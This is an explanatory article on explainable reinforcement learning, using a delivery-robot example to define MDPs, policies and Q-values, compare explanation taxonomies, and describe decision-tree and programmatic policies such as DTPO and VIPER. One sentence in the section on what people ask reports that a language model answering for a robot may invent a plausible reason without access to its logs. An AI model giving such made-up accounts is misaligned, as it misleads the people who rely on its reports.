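# Explanations of reinforcement-learning agents: post-hoc or intrinsic, global or local, proactive or reactive, and the case of policy graphs

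## What there is to explain in a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores, without being shown the right action. Researchers have applied the method to games, robotics, driving and the planning of medical treatment. What the agent has learned is usually stored in a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, and a person who inspects those numbers cannot read the agent's reasons from them.

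Explainable reinforcement learning aims to make reinforcement-learning agents understandable to people. Its methods differ in when they produce an explanation, how much behaviour the explanation covers and how far into the future it extends. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found three targets of explanation: the agent's overall way of acting, one stretch of its behaviour, or one action in one situation. All of this work uses the same few definitions, which a small example can illustrate.

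### A delivery robot

Imagine a delivery robot in an office corridor with a dock at one end, where it loads parcels and recharges, a hall in the middle, and a delivery point at the far end. A member of staff sees the robot in the hall with a parcel on board, a few metres from the delivery point. The robot turns round and drives back towards the dock, and the staff member wants to know why.

The state describes the situation in which the agent chooses an action. For this robot it consists of a location (dock, hall or delivery point), a battery level (full or low) and a parcel (on board or not), which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The actions are to drive forward, to drive back and to charge. The reward is a number that scores each step. It is 10 for a delivery, −20 if the battery runs flat and a person has to fetch the robot, and 0 otherwise. A delivery or a flat battery ends the run. A full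 battery always lasts to the delivery point. With a low battery, the robot can move between the dock and the hall without running flat, but it runs flat one time in five on the way from the hall to the delivery point.

Researchers write a problem of this kind as a Markov decision process. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier survey of the same name, give it five parts:

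M = (S, A, T, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes an action. For example, if the agent drives forward from the hall on a low battery, the probability is 0.8 for a delivery and 0.2 for a flat battery. R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything from the past that still matters. The agent starts out knowing neither T nor R and has to learn from experience.

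A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses. A deterministic policy names one action for each state, π(s) = a. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability:

π(a | s) = the probability that the agent takes action a in state s

If the robot turns back from the hall nine times in ten when it has a low battery and a parcel, then π(back | hall, low, parcel) = 0.9. This randomness matters for explanation because when the robot drives on towards the delivery point, that may just be the one time in ten that it doesn't turn back, and nothing about the hall would distinguish that occasion from the other nine.

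A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of behaviour. Here it runs from the hall back to the dock, through a charge, and then forward twice to the delivery point. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that an explanation of behaviour has to show an action's purpose within a trajectory, not just the reasons for one isolated decision. Their example is a cook who boils water, cooks the pasta and adds the sauce. Anyone who has seen this pattern before can predict the second step from the first.

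The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], starting in state s and following π

E is the average over random outcomes, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the same expected sum for an agent that first takes action a in state s and then follows π. It gives a value for each action, so it can be used to compare the action the agent took with the others it could have taken.

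Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot charges when it reaches the dock on a low battery and otherwise heads for the delivery point. Driving forward from the hall on a low battery has a Q-value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. Driving back earns nothing for three steps and then 10 for the delivery, which gives a discounted value of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A policy that picks the action with the higher Q-value therefore turns back, even though driving forward has the higher expected immediate reward, 4 against 0. The choice also depends on γ, because with γ = 0.7 turning back is worth only 3.43, and a robot trained with that discount would drive forward in the same situation.

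### Why nobody can read the policy off the machine

With twelve states, a person could write the whole policy on a card. A more realistic robot might record its battery as a percentage and its position on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. With the parcel, that makes 100 × 2,500 × 2 = 500,000 states, and a camera would add many more. Milani and colleagues explain that large or continuous state spaces make it impossible to store the policy or the Q-function exactly, so most methods approximate one or both with a neural network. The network takes in the features of the state and outputs an action, or a number for each action. It must respond to a low battery, but no single number inside it has to represent "low battery".

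Up to this point the difficulty is the same as with any neural network. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent choosing one action and a classifier labelling one picture both turn many input features into one output. Techniques for explaining classifiers can therefore explain a single decision of an agent with little change, but explaining more than one step is harder.

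### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a classification

Suppose the office also has a scanner that reads the room number on each parcel. Its makers trained it by supervised learning, using pictures labelled with the correct number. Every picture has a right answer, and a mistake on one parcel does not affect which parcel comes next. Examining the picture and the network is enough to explain one reading.

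The robot never had a right answer to copy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent of this kind receives a reward only after acting, and the feedback may come long after the decision that mattered. Connecting the feedback to that decision is the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes it as a longstanding challenge, since most decision problems give feedback that is noisy and delayed and carries little or no information about causes.

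Training solves the problem without recording the reasons for the solution, which makes the agent's choices hard to explain. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action. After every step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate at the next state. The robot's reward of 10 for a delivery first raises the estimate for the action just before it, driving forward from the hall on a full battery. Over later runs the estimate for leaving the dock fully charged climbs to 9, the estimate for charging to 8.1, and the estimate for turning back in the hall to 7.29. The robot now makes the better choice, but it does so based on a single number, 7.29, which doesn't show that charging played a part. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the general point that an agent ends up with at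 most a preference for one action over others, or a higher value for it, and that the reason for the preference is lost during learning.

A second complication is that the agent's actions determine which states it meets next. This violates the common statistical assumption that data points are independent and come from one fixed source. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives this violation, together with delayed rewards and credit assignment, as the reason so few explanation methods existed for these agents. The agent also has no natural counterpart to the scanner's labelled pictures, so methods that explain a decision using the training data need adjusting.

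Because the steps are linked, the cause of a decision may lie outside the moment of decision. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with an agent that must pick up a key, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it, on a board where some squares are ice and carry a small risk of a large penalty. When a user asks why the agent moved right, the answer may be that it picked up the blue key earlier, that the blue lock lies in that direction, or that it puts speed above safety and accepts the risk of the ice. Similarly, the delivery robot may make a move because it left the dock that morning without a full charge, because it is on its way to charge now, or because the penalty for a flat battery is twice the reward for a delivery.

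In a Markov decision process, however, the policy depends only on the present state, which includes the key in hand or the low battery. The missed charge in the morning explains how the robot came to be in the hall with a low battery, but not why the policy makes it turn in that state.

Good actions can also look pointless when the agent takes them. Krajna and colleagues point to chess and Go, where a move's usefulness may become apparent only much later in the game. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which a traveller in a maze loses time by leaving the path to fetch a key, then makes it up later because the key opens a shortcut. If the shortcut were blocked, fetching the key would be a waste. The robot's turn has the same structure. If the charger were out of order, driving back would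 only postpone the gamble on the last leg and would be worth 0.9² × 4 = 3.24, so driving on, worth 4, would be the better choice. The turn makes sense only because the robot charges afterwards, and a member of staff who sees only the turn cannot know that it will.

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez add an example in which the same policy is optimal for different reasons. An agent makes two moves, and its best policy is to choose the same action both times. Under one reward function, that action earns 0.5 on the first move, where the alternative would have earned 1, and then 2.5 on the second, so the agent accepts a smaller reward at first to get a larger one later. Under another, the action earns 1.5 each time, against 1 for the alternative, so the first move is worth making regardless of the second. Similarly, a complete record of what the robot does in all twelve states could still leave the staff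 member's question unanswered, because a robot whose designers had added a small reward for being near the dock might turn at the same spot.

An explainer can also use the sequence of an agent's steps, whereas a single picture of a parcel label has no earlier or later steps to use. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) compares a single step of an agent to a single classification, and argues that a chain of steps, remembered or predicted, can show how one event led to another and which long-term goal an action served.

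### What people ask

The staff member's "why" is only one of the questions that a person may put about an agent. For the purposes of comparing methods, five are enough:

- What will it do here? With a parcel on board and a low battery in the hall, which way will the robot drive?
- When does it do this? Does the robot turn back whenever the battery is low, or only when it is carrying a parcel?
- Why this and not that? Why did it drive back to the dock when it could have gone on to the delivery point?
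- What is it after? Is the robot going to charge, taking the parcel back, or following no discernible aim?
- Can people trust it in a new place? Would it still turn back in time in a building with a longer corridor?

*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on which of these questions matter to people. Its 100 participants saw short videos and written reports of household robots at work and asked 1,893 questions. Requests for details of what the robot had done were the most common, at 21.4 per cent. Why-questions, on which most research in explainable robotics concentrates, made up 9.8 per cent and had the second-lowest average importance of the twelve categories. Participants gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would cope with possible trouble and how it makes sure that it acts correctly, which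 are close to the question of trust in a new place. The videos came from public demonstrations, where presumably little goes wrong, and only a few of the written reports mentioned a failure. People who had just seen a robot make a mistake, such as carrying their parcel away, might well rate why-questions higher.

Two questions about a robot concern only its policy. One asks what the robot will do in a given state, and the other asks which states lead it to take a given action. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets robots describe their policies and answer both general and targeted queries from the people who work with them.

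Answering "Why this and not that?" requires a comparison. Of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected, 28 per cent named the alternative explicitly, for example by asking why a robot picked an orange and not another fruit. In the rest, the person probably had an alternative in mind and left the robot to infer it. The alternative is easy to guess for the delivery robot, because anyone who sees a parcel a few metres from its destination expects a delivery.

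To identify the robot's goal, one has to follow its trajectory and ideally also examine its reward function. Outside auditors often have no access to the reward function, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that people in that position tend to assume the goal is what a human would have wanted, and may deceive themselves. There is a similar risk when a language model answers for the robot. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that the model may make up a plausible reply if it has no access to the robot's logs and actual decision process.

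Trust in a new place is the hardest of the five to establish, because it concerns states the agent may never have encountered. Suppose the battery usually ran low near a red door in the training building. The network could have learned to turn back when the battery is low or at red doors, and the two rules would produce nearly the same behaviour in that building. In a building without red doors, a robot with the second rule would keep driving until its battery ran out.

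## Three ways to classify an explanation: when it is made, how much it covers, how far ahead it looks

When the delivery robot turns back beside a red door with a low battery, an explanation of that turn may fit both a robot that responds to its battery and one that responds to red doors. An accurate and complete list of the robot's rules would distinguish the two, but the list is certain to be accurate only if the robot runs on it. Researchers classify explanations as intrinsic or post-hoc, local or global, and reactive or proactive.

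The first two pairs come from general explainable AI, which deals mostly with classifiers. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) took them from an overview of that field and used them to sort fifteen methods for explaining reinforcement-learning agents. Krajna and colleagues (2022) added the third pair, which describes how far ahead an explanation looks.

### Intrinsic and post-hoc

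An intrinsic explanation is the policy itself, built in a form that people can read. Suppose the delivery robot's training produced a short list of if-then rules instead of a neural network, including "in the hall with a low battery, drive back". Staff who ask why the robot turned can look up the rule it executed. Puiutta and Veith describe the general method as restricting a model's complexity during training. A small decision tree is the usual example.

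A post-hoc explanation is made after training, by applying a separate method to the finished agent. If the robot runs on a network, an engineer can record a few thousand of its decisions, fit a small decision tree to them and perhaps read the same rule from the tree. The rule is now a description of the robot, and it may be wrong. For instance, if the recordings contain few red doors, the tree may miss how the network responds to them.

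A post-hoc explanation is made after training, but not necessarily after the behaviour it explains. An explanation that the engineer prepares after training but before the robot's first working day is still post-hoc.

### Local and global

A local explanation covers one decision in one state: "It turned back here because its battery was low." A global explanation covers the agent's overall behaviour: "It goes to the dock to charge when its battery is low and heads for the delivery point when its battery is full." From the global explanation, the staff member can also work out when else to expect the robot to turn round.

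Following earlier work on classifiers, Puiutta and Veith connect global explanations with trust in a model and local ones with trust in a single output. The distinction matters for the robot in a new building, because a correct explanation of one turn gives little reason to expect the robot to turn correctly elsewhere.

### Reactive and proactive

Krajna and colleagues call an explanation reactive if it focuses on the immediate moment, and proactive if it refers to longer-term consequences. Their example is a car that stops in the road. The reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it. The proactive one is that the car would otherwise have hit and possibly killed the pedestrian.

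Most people would accept the reactive answer. Krajna and colleagues argue that this is because listeners already know what happens when a car hits a person, so they supply the consequences themselves. The robot's situation is less familiar. A staff member who doesn't know there is a charger at the dock can't infer much from the reactive explanation, "The battery is low." The proactive explanation is that driving on would flatten the battery one time in five, whereas going back lets the robot charge and deliver the parcel four moves from now.

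Krajna and colleagues treat reactive explanation as a special case of proactive explanation, adequate when the setting is familiar or the problem has a short horizon. They argue that explanations should generally be proactive because automated systems will increasingly act in settings where people have no experience. They support this with worked shortest-path examples but did not test it with users.

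A proactive explanation also takes more computation, because it requires a model that predicts the future. Krajna and colleagues distinguish two kinds of predictive model. One represents the environment separately from the policy, so it can predict the results of actions the policy would not choose. The other records only what happens when this policy acts in this environment. The second kind takes much less computation, but if a robot always turns back on a low battery, the model has no information about what would happen if it drove on. It therefore can't be used to explain why the robot turned back instead of driving on.

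### The eight combinations

The three pairs of categories give eight combinations. Krajna and colleagues classified 28 papers on all three pairs, and the table below shows how many fall into each combination. One paper counts twice because they marked it as both global and local.

| When made | Coverage | Horizon | Papers | An example from their list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Global | Reactive | 4 | A controller that consists of if-then rules |
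| Intrinsic | Global | Proactive | 2 | A robot controller that sets itself intermediate goals |
| Intrinsic | Local | Reactive | 0 | None |
| Intrinsic | Local | Proactive | 3 | A block-stacking agent with named subtasks |
| Post-hoc | Global | Reactive | 6 | A decision tree fitted to a network that plays Super Mario |
| Post-hoc | Global | Proactive | 5 | EDGE, which finds the steps that most affect the final reward |
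| Post-hoc | Local | Reactive | 6 | The influence of each car detector on a traffic light's choice |
| Post-hoc | Local | Proactive | 3 | A simulated comparison with the action the user expected |

The block-stacking agent works in the video game Minecraft. To stack two blue blocks, it runs through subtasks such as "find blue", "get blue" and "put blue", and the explanation for a subtask is that the next one requires it. In the last row, a program simulates the agent's own policy and then the policy the user had in mind, and reports how the outcomes differ.

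Explanations that fit the empty row do exist. Anyone who looks up the single rule behind the robot's turn has one that is intrinsic, local and reactive. Surveys usually classify the whole rule list as "global" and don't classify the explanation of a single action separately. Saulières's reason is that such a method mainly produces a readable policy, and the explanation of a single action follows from it.

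The intrinsic and proactive rows are more doubtful. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a systematic review of 189 studies, holds that readable agents do not explain consequences. A policy needs only the current state, so the rule "in the hall with a low battery, drive back" is complete without mentioning the charger. A hierarchical policy is a partial exception, because its upper level selects a goal such as "charge" for its lower level to carry out, so the policy contains some information about what comes next. Two of the five papers in those rows use relations or logical rules instead, which Krajna and colleagues describe without referring to later events. It is hard to see why those rules count as proactive when the if-then rules in the first row count as reactive.

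The pairs are independent in that each concerns a different property, but an ordinary readable policy with no goals written into it will always give reactive explanations. The methods are also unevenly spread across the categories. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a 2026 review of AI for reading tissue images, reports a similar pattern in its field. It calls when an explanation is made and how much it covers independent dimensions, yet finds that most methods are both post-hoc and local. In reinforcement learning, most methods are post-hoc, including 12 of Puiutta and Veith's 15 methods and 19 of Krajna and colleagues' 28 papers. Puiutta and Veith suggest that this is because simplifying a complex model is easier than building a simple one that works. They found roughly equal numbers of global and local methods.

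### Other meanings of "proactive"

In human-robot interaction, "proactive" often describes a robot that offers an explanation before anyone asks for one, regardless of how far ahead the explanation looks. A robot that flashes "battery low" as it turns is proactive in that sense, but its message is reactive in Krajna and colleagues' sense, which is the sense used here. If a staff member has to press a button to learn that the robot will charge and then deliver, the explanation is still proactive in their sense, even though the robot gives it only on request.

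Whether an explanation comes before or after the behaviour is a separate distinction. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) contrasts ex-post explanations, which come after a decision, with ex-ante summaries, which tell users in advance how an agent is likely to behave. In the paper's medical example, an ex-post explanation gives the reasons an agent prescribed a certain drug to a certain patient. An ex-ante summary shows the treatment the agent would choose for each of a range of patients, so that a clinician can decide whether to use the agent at all.

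Amir and colleagues pair ex-ante with global and ex-post with local, which fits most of the work they review, but other combinations are possible. A sign at the dock that showed what the robot will do at its next stop would be ex-ante and local. An ex-ante summary can also be purely reactive, if it lists states and actions without their consequences. It is usually post-hoc as well, since someone has to train the agent before summarising it.

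### Where the labels strain

Researchers don't always agree on how to apply these labels, and sometimes a single paper is inconsistent. Krajna and colleagues classify as global a method that produces saliency maps for agents playing Atari games. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected one decision. Yet they also criticize this group of methods for explaining only the current decision and not the overall process. Perhaps they chose the label because the Atari work aimed to learn about the agents' strategies by looking at many maps. Each map is still local, and any global conclusion comes from the person looking at them.

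Reward decomposition is hard to classify under all three pairs. The designer splits the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. For the delivery robot, the value of 4 for driving on with a low battery would split into 8 for the likely delivery and −4 for the risk of a flat battery. Puiutta and Veith call the method global, while Krajna and colleagues call it local. Krajna and colleagues also call it reactive, although both numbers are expectations about what will happen next. Both surveys class it as post-hoc, but Milani and colleagues object that the designer has to split the reward before learning begins, so explanations of this type generally cannot be made afterwards. However, someone with a simulator and the reward function could run a finished robot many times and add up each kind of reward separately. This would give the separate values for the robot's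 actual policy, but not the estimates that guided its training.

Bekkemoen handles the awkward cases by using three groups instead of two. In 18 studies, people can read the agent directly. In 61, the agent or its training is changed so that it produces explanations, and in 112, the agent is left as it is and explained afterwards. A few studies fall into more than one group. The second group includes networks with an attention mechanism, a component that weights some parts of the input more heavily than others and so indicates what the network used. Bekkemoen calls this group "intrinsic explainability", an unfortunate name because the policy is still a network that nobody can read. The division is still useful in practice, because the owner of a finished robot cannot use a method from the second group without retraining or at least fine-tuning the robot.

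Hayes and Shah's system for robots that describe their own policies is hard to classify for a different reason. It keeps a list of true-or-false statements about the state, such as "at delivery area", and reports which ones accompany each action. Krajna and colleagues call it global and proactive, while Milani and colleagues group it with methods that explain single actions. Both views of its scope have some support, because the system answers both "When do you charge?", which concerns many states, and "Why didn't you deliver?", which concerns one. The proactive label is harder to defend, because the statements describe the present state and Krajna and colleagues themselves remark that the method doesn't explain why the agent acted.

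Much of this confusion goes away if we apply the labels to each explanation rather than to the method that produced it. For example, the same decision tree can give a global explanation to someone who reads all of it and a local one to someone who follows a single branch.

### Sorting by what is explained

Saulières reports that the field has no agreed taxonomy. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that pursue several objectives at once, still describes intrinsic/post-hoc and global/local as a commonly used scheme, but does not mention reactive and proactive. Bekkemoen keeps a version of the reactive/proactive distinction, but only within local explanations, which either refer to consequences or use only the immediate context.

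Many recent surveys instead classify explanations by what they are about. Milani and colleagues use three headings: the features of the state that affected an action, the learning process and the task, and the policy's long-term behaviour. The second heading includes explanations that don't fit well into the three pairs. For example, some methods search the training data for the experiences whose removal would most change the agent's Q-values. Such a method might trace the robot's turn to a few training runs in which the battery ran flat. Such an explanation refers to the past, so it is neither reactive nor proactive.

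Saulières classifies methods by what they explain and also by how they produce the explanation, with intrinsic and post-hoc as categories of the second kind. This separates two questions that are often confused when an explanation is called "global". Bekkemoen points out that a readable copy of a policy and a selection of revealing clips are both global explanations, but only the copy can be used to explain why the agent took a specific action.

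*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies methods differently, with separate levels for input features, states, training data and models. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) adopts these four levels, connects the first two with local, post-hoc explanation, and says that methods at the level of training data summarise broader behaviour. The levels match the distinction between local and global only loosely. EDGE and AIRS, for example, are similar methods that look for critical states, and both start from a collection of recorded trajectories. Yet the 2025 survey describes EDGE as a global explanation of the policy network and AIRS as a local one that finds the critical steps in a given trajectory.

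Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled the categories of three surveys and counted the papers under each target of explanation. They found 192 on policies and 105 on single actions, but only 11 on trajectories, 17 on learning and 3 on the agent's objectives. They argue that none of these targets fits a recurring behaviour. They imagine a music service that works well but answers one request in ten with "The Final Countdown". No single choice of the song needs explaining, since the song itself is fine, and an explanation of the entire policy would make the fault hard to see among everything the service does properly.

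Their remedy is to define a behaviour as a function that gives every policy a number:

m : Π → ℝ

Π is the set of possible policies, ℝ is the real numbers, and a higher m(π) means the policy π shows the behaviour more strongly. For the delivery robot, m could be the probability of turning back from the hall with a parcel and a low battery, which was 0.9 in the earlier example. The staff member's question becomes "Why is m(π) as high as 0.9?", which is broader than a question about this morning's turn and much narrower than a question about everything the robot does. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could answer questions in this form, but they have not yet implemented a method that does so.

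### What access a method needs

The three pairs help people choose a method. Someone using a post-hoc explanation needs to check it against the policy, which is unnecessary with an intrinsic one. A safety inspector will want global coverage, while a member of staff puzzled by a robot's detour will usually want to know its consequences. But neither can tell from the pairs whether they can use a method on the robot they have.

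That depends partly on whether a method is model-specific or model-agnostic, and writers define these terms in two ways. Puiutta and Veith call a method model-specific if it works only on one model or class of models, and model-agnostic if it works on any. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on explaining classifiers, calls a method model-specific if it uses knowledge of the model's internals, and model-agnostic if it doesn't. The two definitions often agree, since a method that reads a network's internals works only on networks.

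Puiutta and Veith add that post-hoc methods are usually model-agnostic, but there are many exceptions. Milani and colleagues describe post-hoc methods that turn a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory, into a small diagram of states and transitions. These methods only work for agents that have such a network. According to the 2026 review, most methods in pathology are both post-hoc and model-specific.

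Methods also differ in how much access to the agent they need. Bekkemoen notes that fitting a readable copy to an agent takes only a record of states with the corresponding actions or Q-values. Some methods for finding important inputs feed the agent altered states and observe its output. Others need the network itself to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input would affect the output. Methods that need less access to the agent tend to need more access to its environment, through either a simulator or a large store of past behaviour.

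An office that leases its delivery robot may have only a log of positions, battery levels and moves. That is enough to fit a decision tree that copies the robot, but Milani and colleagues warn that a copy learned from recorded behaviour may fail in situations the recordings don't contain. For example, a log from a building without red doors would contain no evidence of how the robot responds to them.

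## Policies that are readable by design, and readable copies of unreadable ones

A decision tree fitted to a delivery robot's log is only a copy of the robot's policy, but a tree could also control the robot directly. Researchers can train a readable policy from the start, or they can train a neural network, copy it into a readable policy and deploy the copy.

Readable policies are usually decision trees. Each test in the tree compares a feature of the state with a threshold, such as "Is the battery below 20 per cent?", and the answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which names an action. According to *SPOT* (2025), a paper on training such trees, a small tree is readable because a person can follow the path from state to action by hand and each test on the path is a rule that makes sense by itself.

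### Training a tree directly

To train a neural network, a program repeatedly calculates how a slight change to each number in the network would affect the result, then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves it. This method doesn't work for decision trees, because raising the battery threshold from 20 to 21 per cent changes nothing for most states and may reverse the action for the few in between.

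Some researchers get round the problem with a "soft" tree, which follows every branch to some degree, and harden it into an ordinary tree after training. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the hardened tree can perform much worse than the soft one. Their own algorithm, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), uses ordinary trees throughout and fits a new one in every round:

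1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and record the states, actions and rewards.
3. Estimate the advantage of each action, meaning how much better things went than expected from that state. A separate neural network supplies the expected value.
4. For each recorded step, calculate target probabilities that make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
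5. Fit a new tree that predicts the targets from the states, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
6. Update the value network and repeat, for 1,500 rounds in the main experiments. Every ten rounds, test a version of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action. The best of these versions is the final policy.

The targets in step 4 come from the formula

Y = σ(l + η∇L)

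where l holds the logarithms of the current action probabilities and η is the learning rate. L is the objective, which multiplies the new probability of the action taken, relative to its old probability, by the advantage. ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and the function σ turns the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the delivery robot still picks among its three actions at random. It turns back from the hall on a low battery, and this goes better than expected, with an advantage of 1. With η = 1, the target for turning back on that step rises from 0.33 to 0.58. When the algorithm fits the next tree, it looks for tests, such as one on the battery, that group steps with similar targets.

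The value network is as unreadable as any other, but it takes no part in choosing actions and isn't needed after training. A more practical drawback is that each new tree learns only from the latest batch, so the batch must be large enough to preserve what the previous tree had learned.

On CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, DTPO produced a good tree with only four leaves. The tree tests which way the pole is turning and leaning. Vos and Verwer describe its two halves as almost equal and interpret the tree as one rule, which is to move towards the side where the pole is leaning.

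*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents another direct method, SYMPOL. It applies gradients to a hard tree, so people read the same tree that training optimised. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL was consistently among the best of the readable models on the control tasks tested.

### Policies as short programs

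A policy can also be a short program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. The space of possible programs is enormous, so a person first supplies a sketch, a template that restricts the programs' form. For the car, the sketch allowed if-then-else conditions that switch between PID controllers, which are standard devices that correct an error according to its present size, its recent sum and its rate of change.

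The program found for the accelerator reads only two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the target engine speed is 0.44 on the sensor's scale, and otherwise it is 0.40. The rest of the program is arithmetic for reaching the target speed.

To find such a program, Verma and colleagues first trained a neural network to drive. Their algorithm then repeatedly looked for a program similar to its current one but with actions closer to the network's. Without the network's guidance, the search found a program that drove much more slowly on the easier of two tracks, and in twelve hours it found none that could finish the harder one. The resulting program is readable by design, but the method finds it partly by copying the network.

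The programs were slower than the network on the training tracks, taking 1:02 a lap against 54 seconds on the easier track and 2:39 against 1:50 on the harder one. But on four new tracks, the network crashed every time and the programs finished. This suggested that readable policies might also cope better with unfamiliar places.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped better on new tracks simply because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for speed along the track. Only 13 of 30 learned the easier track, and only 4 of 15 learned the harder one. Of the 13, about three-quarters finished one new track and 69 per cent finished the other. All four networks that learned the harder track finished both of their new tracks. So a cautious network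 can often transfer to new tracks too, and the programs' success there is weak evidence that being readable helps.

### Copying a network into a tree

Training a readable policy to imitate a network is called distillation. The best-known method for decision trees is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama developed in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) because trees are much easier to check for safety than networks.

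VIPER fits a tree to the network's decisions over several rounds. In the first round, it records the network at work. In each later round, the latest tree acts, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches. These later rounds are needed because the tree's small mistakes lead it into states that the network never visited, so the first recordings contain no examples of them. VIPER adds the new examples to the earlier ones and fits the next tree to a sample of the whole collection. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best. This way of collecting data comes from an earlier algorithm called DAGGER. It seems to matter a good deal. Verma and colleagues used a similar step in their search for driving programs, and without it they found no program that could finish a lap.

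VIPER's own addition is to give more weight to states where a mistake would be costly. It samples each recorded state in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

the difference between the value of the state under the network's policy and the value of the worst available action. When the delivery robot is in the hall with a parcel and a low battery, turning back is worth 7.29 and driving on is worth 4, so the weight is 3.29. With a full battery, driving on is worth 10. The worst mistake is to go back to the dock and return, which delays the delivery by two steps and is worth 8.1, so the weight is only 1.9. A small tree can't get everything right, and the weights steer its few tests towards the low-battery decision.

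This makes the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967. Both learned from seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, not from the picture on the screen. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't give the best possible performance for their size.

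Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which one possible copy disagrees with the original policy in a single state and earns nothing, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. VIPER's weighted measure ranks the second copy higher. That makes sense if the tree will be deployed, but it would be a terrible description of the original policy. Anyone using a distilled tree to explain a network should therefore check how often the two agree, as well as how much reward the tree earns.

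A distilled tree is a post-hoc explanation as long as the delivery robot still runs on its network. It becomes intrinsic if the owner replaces the network with the tree.

In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER copied a network into a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used a program that checks logical formulas to search for any starting position from which the tree could lose, and they found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. They added one test at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses. But the original network did not have this flaw, so a warning based on the tree would have been false for the network. The proof also doesn't cover the network, which may have flaws that nobody has found.

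### What readability costs

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO and VIPER trees of at most 16 leaves with two kinds of neural network. One, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates Q-values and served as VIPER's teacher. The other learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method DTPO is based on. The table gives average returns for six of the 17 tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | DTPO tree | VIPER tree | PPO network | DQN network |
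|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 494 | 367 | 493 | 306 |
| Swing a pole up, then balance it | 414 | 444 | 517 | 599 |
| Hold a pendulum upright | −628 | −207 | −149 | −154 |
| Cross a dangerous 3D grid | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 | 0 |
| Cross a 12 × 12 frozen lake | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A small tree can match a network on some of these tasks, but neither way of producing one is reliable. VIPER fails on the 3D grid because its teacher fails there. DTPO, which has no teacher, does well on that task but badly on the frozen lake. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that even a good teacher isn't always enough for VIPER and a related method, because a small tree may be unable to represent what the teacher does. Each average comes from only three training runs, so small differences mean little.

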